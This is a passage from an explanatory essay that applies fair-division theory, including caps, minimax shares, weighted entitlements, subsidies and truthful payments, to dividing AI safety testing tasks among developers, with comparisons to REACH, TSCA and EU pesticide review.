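With these reports, the algorithm happens to give C only T2 and T4, while B gets T1 and T3. But the guarantee doesn't require this, and in other cases no assignment can satisfy both the restrictions and the caps. For example, if neither A nor C could do T1, T2 or T3, B would have to do all three, which make up 64% of her total and exceed her cap of 49.3%.

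If each developer's cap is computed from only the tasks it may do, the caps can be impossible to meet. Biburger, Megow and Shahkarami (2026) give an example in *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints*. There are six companies, and each pair has one test that only those two may do. All the tests are the same size. Each company can do five of the 15 tests, so its minimax share, calculated by spreading those five over six bundles, is one test. Hill's bound for the five is also less than two tests. But the companies must do an average of 2.5 tests each, so at least one must do three or more.

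Biburger and colleagues therefore use a different proportional share, which divides the cost of each task equally among the developers allowed to do it. If C is not allowed to do T1 or T3, A's share is half of her cost for those two tasks plus a third of her cost for the other five, or 42%. B's share is 39.7%. The other five tasks make up 60% of C's original total cost, so her share is a third of that, or 20%.

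Sun, Wang and Li (2026) independently proposed the same share in *Fair Orientations*. They proved that there is always an assignment in which every developer is within her share after leaving out one of her tasks, and that a fast method finds one. Biburger and colleagues prove this for tasks that are equally burdensome for everyone who may do them. They first split every task equally among those developers, which gives each exactly her share. A 1990 job-scheduling method then turns the fractions into whole tasks, and nobody exceeds her share by more than one task.

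That one task can be large, however, so A could bear up to 82%, which is her share plus T1. A stricter standard lets the developer leave out only her smallest task, but Sun, Wang and Li show that restrictions can make that standard impossible to meet.

Organisers who want tighter caps can assign the restricted tasks first and then compute Hill's bound for the rest. Suppose they give T3 to A and T1 to B, leaving five tasks that are open to everyone. The table shows the resulting limits, in points of each developer's original total.

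| Developer | Restricted task | α for the other five tasks | Cap on the other five | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 25% | 24 | 36 |
| B | 20 | 41.9% | 26 | 46 |
| C | 0 | 26.7% | 29.3 | 29.3 |

All three limits are below the original caps, but this depends on who gets the restricted tasks. If A did T1 and B did T3, A's overall limit would be 64 points. The value of α falls for A, whose worst task is no longer on the list, and rises for B and C, because their totals are smaller.

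The organisers can identify restricted tasks by asking each developer what price she would accept for doing each task. A can name a price for T1, for example, so T1 isn't restricted for her. If a developer says no price would be enough, her restriction doesn't belong in the cost table.

### Tasks that arrive after the division

The algorithm gave A, B and C bundles of 24, 24 and 34 points. Suppose an incident then creates an eighth task, which each of them rates as a 50-point burden. Each developer's total is now 150 points, her worst-task share is 33.3%, and her cap is 44.4% of the new total, or 66.7 points. If the first seven assignments are final, no developer can take the new task within her cap, because A or B would reach 74 points and C would reach 84.

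Reassigning all the tasks from scratch would solve the problem. C could do only the new task for 50 points, A could do T2 to T5 for 44, and B could do T1, T6 and T7 for 34. The theorem guarantees only that such an assignment exists, not that the organisers can reach it from the current one.

Song, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Online MMS Allocation for Chores*, studied tasks that arrive one by one, where the organisers know nothing about later tasks and every assignment is final. They showed that no deterministic rule can guarantee a better bound than n times the minimax share. Giving every task to the same developer also stays within that bound.

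Their proof for two developers, X and Y, imagines an adversary who sees each assignment before choosing the costs of the next task:

1. If X did not take the last task, the next one costs her so much that all earlier tasks become negligible. If she did take it, the next one costs her the same again. If she ever takes two tasks in a row, she has two equal tasks that make up nearly her whole total. An even split would have put one in each bundle, so she bears almost twice her minimax share. The organisers must therefore give Y at least one of every two tasks.
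2. Until Y takes something, each new task costs her far more than all the earlier ones together. Her first task is therefore huge compared with everything before it.
3. After that, each new task costs Y very little as long as she took the one before. If X takes a task, the next one costs Y as much as her first. X can't take two in a row, so Y has to take it. She then has two huge tasks and bears almost twice her minimax share.
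4. If X never takes another task, Y keeps collecting small ones until together they cost as much as her first task. Again she bears almost twice her minimax share.

For more developers, the paper builds the sequence in stages, repeatedly using the sequence for a smaller group to force one more developer to take tasks.

The same result shows that Hill's bound cannot be guaranteed for final assignments. A developer who bears almost n times her minimax share bears almost the entire burden as she measures it, because her minimax share is at least an nth of that total. With three developers, no single task can then account for much more than a third of her total, so Hill's bound for her is at most 50%, but she bears nearly 100%.

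Song and colleagues call their example arguably impractical because its costs keep growing by enormous factors, which audit costs are unlikely to do. The paper also has a method whose factor depends on how many different costs each developer has, or on the ratio between its largest and smallest costs. If each developer has only two different costs, the factor is about 3.7, which is an improvement for six companies but useless for three, where any assignment stays within a factor of 3. The small example with T8 is perhaps more worrying for organisers, because it needs only one large surprise.

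Restrictions on who may do a task make late arrivals even harder to handle. In an example based on one by Biburger and colleagues, there are nine companies and three equal tests that any of them may do, and the organisers give the tests to three different companies. A fourth test then arrives that only those three may do, so one of them ends up with two tests, though its adjusted share is only two thirds of a test. When each task is equally burdensome for everyone who may do it, the best achievable factor for the share with one task left out grows with the square root of the number of developers. Without restrictions, organisers could meet that standard exactly.

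### Swaps, schedules and batches

The organisers can do much better if developers may exchange tasks that nobody has started. Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division of Chores with Upgrade Recourse*, allow a swap only if each task a developer gives up has its own replacement that is no more burdensome for that developer. With this rule, the best possible factor for n developers falls from n to 2 − 1/n, or about 1.67 for three developers.

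Their method gives the developers a fixed order of turns, such as A, B, C, A, B, C. When a task arrives, the developer with the first turn compares it with the task already held for that turn, keeps the one it finds less burdensome, and passes the other on. The developer with each later turn does the same, and the task left at the end goes to a new last turn. The outcome is the same as if the developers had waited for all the tasks and then picked in that order, so it also passes EF1, the envy test.

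If the three developers had used this method from the start, A would hold 32 points, B 18 and C 30 before the incident. Nobody would want to swap anything for the eighth task, so B, who has the new last turn, would have to take it. That would bring B to 68 points, slightly above the 66.7 that Hill's bound allows her. The method therefore limits the damage but doesn't keep every developer within the bound.

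Information about the future also helps. For three developers, Huang and Teh reduce the factor to 1.4 for the final assignment if the organisers know the remainder when the final number of tasks is divided by five. Li, Lin and colleagues cite an earlier result that a factor of 2 − 1/n is possible without swaps if the organisers know each developer's total cost in advance. A yearly budget might give them a rough estimate of that total.

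Chen (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division*, assumes that the organisers know the whole schedule and all the costs in advance but must assign each task permanently when it arrives. Among n developers, there is then always a plan that keeps each developer's cost to at most 2 − 1/n times its minimax share after every arrival. For two or three developers, no lower factor can be guaranteed in every case.

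EF1 is much harder to maintain when tasks arrive over time. *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores* (Teh, 2026) gives an example in which three tasks cost one developer 3, 1 and 3 and another 1, 3 and 3. If the first developer takes the first task and the second takes the second, the assignment satisfies EF1. But whoever then takes the third task has two tasks that cost 3 each. Even after leaving one out, that developer still bears a cost of 3, while the other's task would cost them only 1, so EF1 fails. Swapping the first two tasks avoids this. With two developers, such a plan always exists. With three or more, Teh proves that some schedules have no such plan, even if the organisers relax EF1 by any fixed factor.

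Dividing tasks in batches is the simplest way to keep Hill's bound. The organisers collect tasks until a set date, compute new caps for that batch and run the ordinary algorithm. The cap then holds within each batch, but α usually rises because each batch has fewer tasks. Suppose three developers share twelve equal tasks a year. In one yearly batch, α is 8.3% and each developer does four tasks. In three batches of four, α is 25% and the cap is 50%, so the same developer could do two tasks in each batch and end the year with six. The organisers can reduce this risk by choosing the assignment within the caps that best evens out the year's burdens.

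Yearly batches suit planned work, such as routine tests, but an incident may need a response sooner. If incidents have created extra work in past years, the organisers could add incident duty to the yearly list as a separate task. Whoever takes it handles whatever comes up. This keeps the list fixed, but somebody has to estimate the burden of incidents that haven't happened yet. If the estimate is large, incident duty may become the worst task and change α for everyone.

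### Estimates that turn out too low

Red-team campaigns can also overrun. When tasks are assigned, a developer can compare her cap only with estimated costs. Suppose C estimates that all seven tasks would cost her $20 million, and her cap is $8 million. She is assigned T1 and T4, which she expects to cost $6.8 million. If T1 costs $6 million instead of $4 million, she pays $8.8 million. The organisers have kept their promise, which covered only her estimated costs, but she has overspent a budget based on the cap.

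Her cap would have been higher if everyone had known the true cost. Her total would have been $22 million, her worst-task share 27.3% and her cap $10.7 million, but she would still have to find the extra $800,000. A recalculated cap can also fall below the actual cost. If B did T1, T3 and T5, estimated at 48 points, and T5 cost 20 points instead of 10, her tasks would cost 58 points but her recalculated cap would be only 52. A developer with a single task can never exceed a recalculated cap, but she can still exceed her budget.

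If bids for a task vary widely, or the developer has never done the task before, the cost estimate may be unreliable. The organisers can ask for upper limits instead of best estimates. A contractor's fixed-price bid would be a good basis for such a limit. If no task costs more than its quoted limit, no bundle costs more than the sum of its limits, and a dollar cap based on those limits will hold. If C raises every quote by half, α stays at 20% and her cap rises from $8 million to $12 million. If only T1 is uncertain and she raises that quote from $4 million to $6 million, α rises to 27.3% and her cap to $10.7 million.

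For a very uncertain task, the organisers could assign a small pilot now and leave the rest for the next batch. If A quoted 10 points for a pilot of T1, her total for the current list would fall from 100 points to 70, her α from 40% to 17.1%, and her cap from 40 points to 29. The remaining work could still make up a large part of the next batch, and whoever ran the pilot may now have a laboratory that would lower her quote for it. The organisers should therefore collect new quotes before they assign it.

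## Unequal responsibility and payments between developers

Hill's bound assumes that A, B and C should carry equal parts of the work, and even perfect quotes would not settle whether they should. Two developers with the same costs get the same cap, even if one is ten times larger or has released a much more dangerous model.

### Equal parts, revenue, computing power or risk

Equal parts are easy to defend when every member gets the same test results and uses the same software. The members have no figures to argue about, and a large company can't demand more control over the tests by arguing that it does more of them. But a third of the list might be a minor expense for a large company and occupy most of a small company's safety staff.

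Revenue reflects ability to pay, and accountants already check it. But most of the revenue of a company that mainly sells phones or advertising has nothing to do with AI, so the group would have to agree on which part counts. A developer that gives its models away could earn almost nothing from them and still create a lot of risk.

Computing power is a closer measure of what a model can do. Illinois uses both measures to decide which developers need an audit, but only as thresholds. Dividing audit work in proportion to computing power would require exact counts, which companies prefer to keep secret. It would also give an inefficient developer more work than an efficient one with an equally dangerous model.

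Giving riskier developers a larger share of the work follows the logic of pollution rules. *Tight Subsidy Bounds for Weighted Proportional Allocation of Mixed Manna* (Garg, Sharma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a company with higher emissions taking on more environmental duties, and *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* (Garg, Sharma and Wu, 2025) uses an industry that produces more waste. Emissions can be metered, but the risk from an AI model is largely what the tests are supposed to find out. If a bad result raised a developer's share of next year's work, competitors who ran the tests would gain from reporting one. AI revenue is probably the most workable basis for dividing the work in a new group, despite its faults.

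### Responsibilities of 50, 30 and 20%

Suppose the group settles on responsibilities of 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Each developer's proportional share is then that percentage of its own total cost, instead of the 33.3% it would be with equal responsibilities.

The algorithm for Hill's bound gave A, B and C burdens of 24%, 24% and 34%, and C's share is now far too large. The assignment with the lowest total percentage fits much better. A does T2, T3 and T5 for 32%, B does T4, T6 and T7 for 26%, and C does T1 for 20%. But a guarantee has to hold whatever burdens the tasks place on the developers.

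Nobody appears to have published a version of Hill's bound for unequal responsibilities. Li, Li and Liu treat the developers who remain after each step of their proof as equals, and Li, Moulin and colleagues do not mention responsibilities in their list of open problems.

One workaround is to create ten equal seats and give five to A, three to B and two to C. Hill's bound for ten participants then applies to each seat, and a developer's cap is the sum of its seats' caps. This works tolerably when every task is tiny. If each developer's worst task were 1% of its total, the caps would be about 54%, 33% and 22%. It fails with the real list because every seat's cap has to allow for the worst task. A's five seats would each have a cap of 40%, for a total of 200%.

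### A cap from rounded responsibilities

In *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, Babaioff and Feige (2024) found a cap on each developer's cost that organisers can always meet. They round each responsibility up to a fraction of the form 1/k, so A's 50% stays at 1/2, B's 30% becomes 1/3 and C's 20% stays at 1/5. The cap is what a developer would bear if k developers with its own costs took turns choosing tasks and it had the worst position. This equals the total cost of its worst task and every kth task after that, with tasks sorted from most to least costly.

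A's cap is the cost of ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is 40 + 12 + 8 + 8 = 68%. B's is ranks 1, 4 and 7, or 44%, and C's is ranks 1 and 6, or 30%. (The paper's main definition rounds an exact 1/2 up to 1, which would leave A with no protection, but a footnote confirms that the results also hold for the version used here.)

To meet these caps, the organisers write an order of turns, starting from the last turn and working backwards:

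1. Each developer starts with a balance equal to her responsibility.
2. Any developer with a positive balance may have the turn. The balances always add up to 1, so there is always someone to choose.
3. Whoever gets the turn loses 1 from her balance, and then every balance grows by its owner's responsibility.

No balance ever falls as low as −1, so a developer with a responsibility of at most 1/k has at most j of the last jk turns. If she had more, her balance would be at most j − (j + 1) = −1. As in the earlier conversion from ranks to tasks, her costs are therefore no higher than those of the ranks in her cap.

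The order A, B, A, A, B, A, C follows these rules. If everyone takes the least costly task left and breaks ties by task number, A does T2, T3, T5 and T6 for a burden of 40%, B does T4 and T7 for 18%, and C does T1 for 20%. The order A, B, A, A, C, B, A is also valid, but it leaves A with T1 at the end and a burden of 68%, while B bears 24% and C 14%. Organisers have a lot of freedom in choosing the order, but as with any order of turns, they should settle it before anyone reports costs.

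### Why the factor is 2

Babaioff and Feige proved that this cap is at most twice any other guarantee that depends only on a developer's own costs and responsibility. The comparison requires that taking on more responsibility never lower a developer's cap, so B, at 30%, can't have a lower cap than she would at 25%. If four developers each had B's costs and 25% of the responsibility, at least one would bear 26% or more, because the heaviest bundle in B's most even four-way split costs 26%. B's cap must therefore be at least 26%. The same reasoning gives minimum caps of 52% for A, from a two-way split, and 22% for C, from a five-way split. C's minimum is above her proportional share.

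No cap can always stay within a factor smaller than 2 of every rival cap. Suppose two developers, with 95% and 5% of the responsibility, must divide twenty equal tasks. One rule limits anyone with at least half the responsibility to ten tasks. Another limits anyone with 5% or less to one task. Neither rule limits anyone else, and organisers could satisfy either one by itself. But if the smaller developer does two or more tasks, it does at least twice what the second rule allows. Otherwise, the larger developer does at least nineteen, which is at least 1.9 times what the first rule allows. With more tasks and a more unequal split of responsibility, this ratio approaches 2.

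The example works only if one developer has nearly all the responsibility. When every developer's responsibility is small, Babaioff and Feige could rule out only factors below 1.5, so a better cap may exist for large groups of similar companies.

Their proof also provides a cap based on the worst task alone. It has the same form as the simple lottery's cap, with k in place of the number of developers:

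cap = α + (1 − α)/k

This bound is 70% for A, 50.7% for B and 36% for C. With equal responsibilities it is usually looser than Hill's bound, but it is the closest substitute available to a finance department that knows only its total and its worst task.

A different standard gives a better guarantee to a small developer facing a large task. *Almost (Weighted) Proportional Allocations for Indivisible Chores* (2021) shows that tasks can always be assigned so that each developer's burden is within her proportional share after removing any one of her tasks, even the smallest. If she has two or more tasks, removing the smallest takes away at most half of her burden, so her full burden is at most twice her share. If she has only one task, her burden is at most α. Her cap is therefore the larger of α and twice her responsibility. For a developer with a 5% responsibility and a worst task of 30%,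 the cap is 30%, and no guarantee could be lower. For A, the cap is 100%, which gives her no protection.

This standard can also be wasteful. *On the Incompatibility of Weighted PROPX and Pareto Optimality for Indivisible Chores* (2026) gives a case with two developers and four tasks in which every assignment that meets the standard could be changed to help one developer without hurting the other.

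### The weighted minimax share

The minimax share has a weighted form too. A developer sorts the tasks into one bundle for each member, using her own costs, and compares each bundle with that member's responsibility. For responsibilities b₁, …, bₙ, developer i's share is

bᵢ × the minimum, over all splits, of the largest c(Pⱼ)/bⱼ

B and C can each split their list into bundles of exactly 50, 30 and 20, so their weighted minimax shares equal their proportional shares. A's costs are all multiples of 4, so she can't make a bundle of 50. Her best split is 52, 28 and 20, so her share is 52%.

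As with equal responsibilities, organisers can't always keep everyone within this share, and here the excess can be much larger. For years the best known factor grew with the number of developers. In October 2025, Seddighin and Seddighin proved in *Improved Weighted Maximin Share Guarantees for Indivisible Chores* that a fixed factor is enough for any number of developers. The current version of their paper gives a factor of 10.8, and a separate group reached 12 at about the same time. A year later, Nguyen, Elbassioni and Rothe (2026) reduced it to about 4.124 in *Improving the Bounds on Approximating Weighted Maximin Share for Chores*.

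Their method first bars each developer from any task that costs her more than about 1.10 times her weighted share. It then treats the remaining tasks as divisible, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that these can be split so that no developer's load exceeds about 3.02 times her share. Turning the fractions back into whole tasks adds at most one permitted task to each load, so no developer bears more than about 4.12 times her share (3.02 + 1.10). Nguyen and colleagues also constructed cases in which the best possible factor approaches e, about 2.718, as the number of developers grows.

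The exact factor for two developers is about 1.366, and Seddighin and Seddighin proved that a factor of about 2.064 is enough for three. The table compares the resulting caps.

| Developer | Responsibility (%) | Rounded round-robin cap (%) | Cap from the worst task alone (%) | 2.064 × weighted minimax share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 68 | 70 | 107.3 |
| B | 30 | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 36 | 41.3 |

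A cap of 107% gives A no guarantee. Another candidate, from Feige and Huang, limits each developer's cost to 1.733 times her "anyprice share". Suppose the tasks have prices that add up to 1, and the developer must choose tasks whose prices total at least her responsibility. Her anyprice share is what those tasks cost her under the prices that are worst for her. In the example, the resulting caps are about 90%, 55% and 38%, which are also looser than the round-robin caps.

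### What payments change

All these caps are loose because each task has to be assigned whole to one developer. Money can be divided. If a single task would cost either of two equally responsible developers $1 million, one can do it and receive $500,000 from the other.

The same idea works for any list of tasks and any split of responsibility. The organisers give each task to the developer who can do it for the least money, then split the total bill by responsibility. The bill can't be higher than what any one developer would pay to do every task alone. So a developer with 30% of the responsibility pays at most 30% of what doing every task would cost that developer. This is the developer's proportional share, and no assignment without payments can guarantee it.

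Suppose, as before, that doing all seven tasks would cost A and C $20 million each and B $5 million. B does all of them, A pays B $2.5 million, and C pays B $1 million. B's net cost is $1.5 million, which is 30% of its total cost for the seven tasks. A's payment is 12.5% of its own total, and C's is 5%.

Limits on how many tasks each developer takes can undo this. If the organisers kept everyone's tasks within the original Hill's bounds, the cheapest assignment would cost $8.7 million, and B's 30% share would be $2.6 million. B would rather do all the work and collect the payments. But there are good reasons to prevent this, since one company would then choose how to run every test and see every result first.

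Payments also require measuring costs in money rather than percentage points, because one percentage point is worth $200,000 to A but only $50,000 to B. Some burdens are hard to price. For example, a company whose only virologists spend a year on T1 may value that year at far more than their salaries.

### How much money is enough

Researchers have mostly studied an outside sponsor who compensates any developer whose burden exceeds her proportional share. The amount the sponsor must pay depends on the monetary cost of the worst single task. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2023) proved in *One Quarter Each (on Average) Ensures Proportionality* that if no task costs any of n equal developers more than M, a total subsidy of nM/4 is enough.

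When each task costs the same for every developer, the proof is short. The organisers again assign tasks from most to least costly, giving each to the developer with the lightest load so far.

1. Suppose q developers end up above the proportional share. The total excess above the share equals the total shortfall below it, because the costs add up to n shares.
2. Take away the last task of each developer who is above. She had no heavier a load before that task than anyone who finished below the share, so she was at least as far below it as they are.
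3. With those q tasks removed, all the gaps below the share add up to the cost of the removed tasks, which is at most qM. The n − q developers who finished below have the smaller gaps, so their part is at most (n − q)/n of that.
4. The subsidy is therefore at most q(n − q)M/n. This is largest when q is about half of n, and it never exceeds nM/4.

For three developers the limit is 2M/3. It can't be lower, because if there is only one task and it costs M, the developer who does it bears 2M/3 more than its share of M/3. For six developers the limit is 1.5M, so if their worst task were a $2 million human trial, $3 million would be enough however many tasks there were.

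The case of unequal responsibilities took longer to settle. Wu, Zhang and Zhou showed that payments totaling at most (n − 1)M/2 are enough, and later work lowered this limit to (n/3 − 1/6)M. The 2025 paper by Garg and his co-authors gave a fast method that stays within the lower limit and also finds a Pareto optimal assignment. Garg and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by showing that, whatever the developers' responsibilities, three developers never need more than 2M/3 in total payments and six never need more than 1.5M.

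Removing envy requires much larger payments. Wu and colleagues show that equal developers may need a total of (n − 1)M, or 5M for a group of six. If five of the six each do one equal task and the sixth does nothing, each of the five must be fully compensated for its task to stop envying the sixth.

These figures are limits for the worst task lists. When A, B and C have responsibilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the assignment that costs them 32%, 26% and 20% respectively needs no subsidy.

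### Paying for honest quotes

If developers are paid what they quote, B will quote more. It is so much cheaper than A and C that it could triple most of its prices and still win the work.

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments remove this temptation. With additive costs, they amount to a separate auction for each task, in which the lowest bidder does the task and is paid the second-lowest quote. A developer's quote affects whether it gets the task but not how much it is paid for doing it, so it can do no better than quote its true cost. Unlike the truthful lotteries, which need no money, this rule always assigns each task to the developer with the lowest cost.

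The drawback is that the payments can exceed the cost of the work. Suppose the full list would cost each of the three developers $20 million. The lowest quotes add up to $15.6 million and the payments to $18.4 million, a premium of 18%. If the full list would cost B only $5 million, B wins every task and receives $16 million.

A and C would have to raise that money. If they split it in proportion to their responsibilities, A would pay five sevenths. A's quotes also set most of the prices. If A quoted $1.4 million for T2 instead of its true cost of $2.4 million, B would still get the task with its quote of $1.3 million, but the price would fall by $1 million and A would save about $714,000. The rule would therefore no longer be truthful. Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that no payment rule can be truthful, always choose the cheapest assignment and balance its budget for every set of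 costs.

Membership fees avoid the problem if the group fixes them before anyone submits a quote, because no quote can then change them. But the fund may run short or build up a surplus, and if it returns the surplus, a member's share can't depend on that member's own quotes.

Truthful payments also do little to spread the workload. Suppose there are three equal tasks and B is 1% cheaper at each. B gets all three, though each developer could have done one. Nisan and Ronen began the study of this problem in 1999 and conjectured that, even with payments, no deterministic truthful rule can always keep the heaviest load below n times the lowest possible, where n is the number of developers. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved it in 2023. The uneven load matters little if money is the only concern, because B is well paid for her extra work, but it is a serious problem if all the tests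 must be finished within three months.

### How chemical and pesticide regulators divide the work

Companies that make the same chemical already share indivisible tests. Under the EU's REACH regulation of 2006, they must share safety data so that nobody repeats an animal study. If a study is missing, one company carries it out for all of them. If they can't agree on which company, the European Chemicals Agency decides. Everyone who needs the study shares its cost equally, unless they agree on a different split. Companies that make or import larger amounts can still pay more overall, because the law requires more data from them and companies pay only for the data they need.

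The US Toxic Substances Control Act also lets one company, or an outside laboratory, run a required test for the rest, who then owe fair reimbursement. If they can't agree on the amount, the Environmental Protection Agency's rules start from each company's share of production. A company that makes 50% of the chemical would normally pay 50% of the cost, much like A, whose responsibility is 50%. This presumption can be challenged, and the law requires the agency to consider market shares and effects on competition when it writes such rules.

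EU member states divide the work of reviewing pesticides by active substance. When an existing approval is up for renewal, the European Commission assigns the substance to a lead state and a second state that assists it. The 2009 pesticide regulation calls for a balance of responsibilities and work among the states but gives no formula. For a new substance, the applicant chooses the lead state. States may charge applicants fees to cover their costs, so they have less need to pay one another.

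| Regime | Who does the work | Who pays | Default key |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | One company for all | Every company that needs the data | Equal parts |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | One company or a laboratory for all | The companies subject to the testing rule | Production volume |
| EU pesticide renewals | A lead state and a second state | Largely the applicants, through fees | A balance of work, with no formula |

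A pool of tests on an outside company's open-weight model most resembles the two chemical regimes, since every member needs the same result about the same object. Neither regime limits how much testing one company may have to do, because the other companies reimburse it. Reimbursement works partly because commercial laboratories sell toxicology studies, so companies can refer to market prices when they negotiate payment. AI developers could use the same arrangement for tasks that contractors already price, such as benchmarks.

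Scarce specialists are more like the staff of a pesticide agency. When glyphosate came up for renewal again, the EU had France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden review it jointly instead of leaving it to one lead state. Developers could likewise share a task that would occupy one member's whole biology team, if the work allows it. If it doesn't, a cap on tasks still protects that team in a way that a payment can't.
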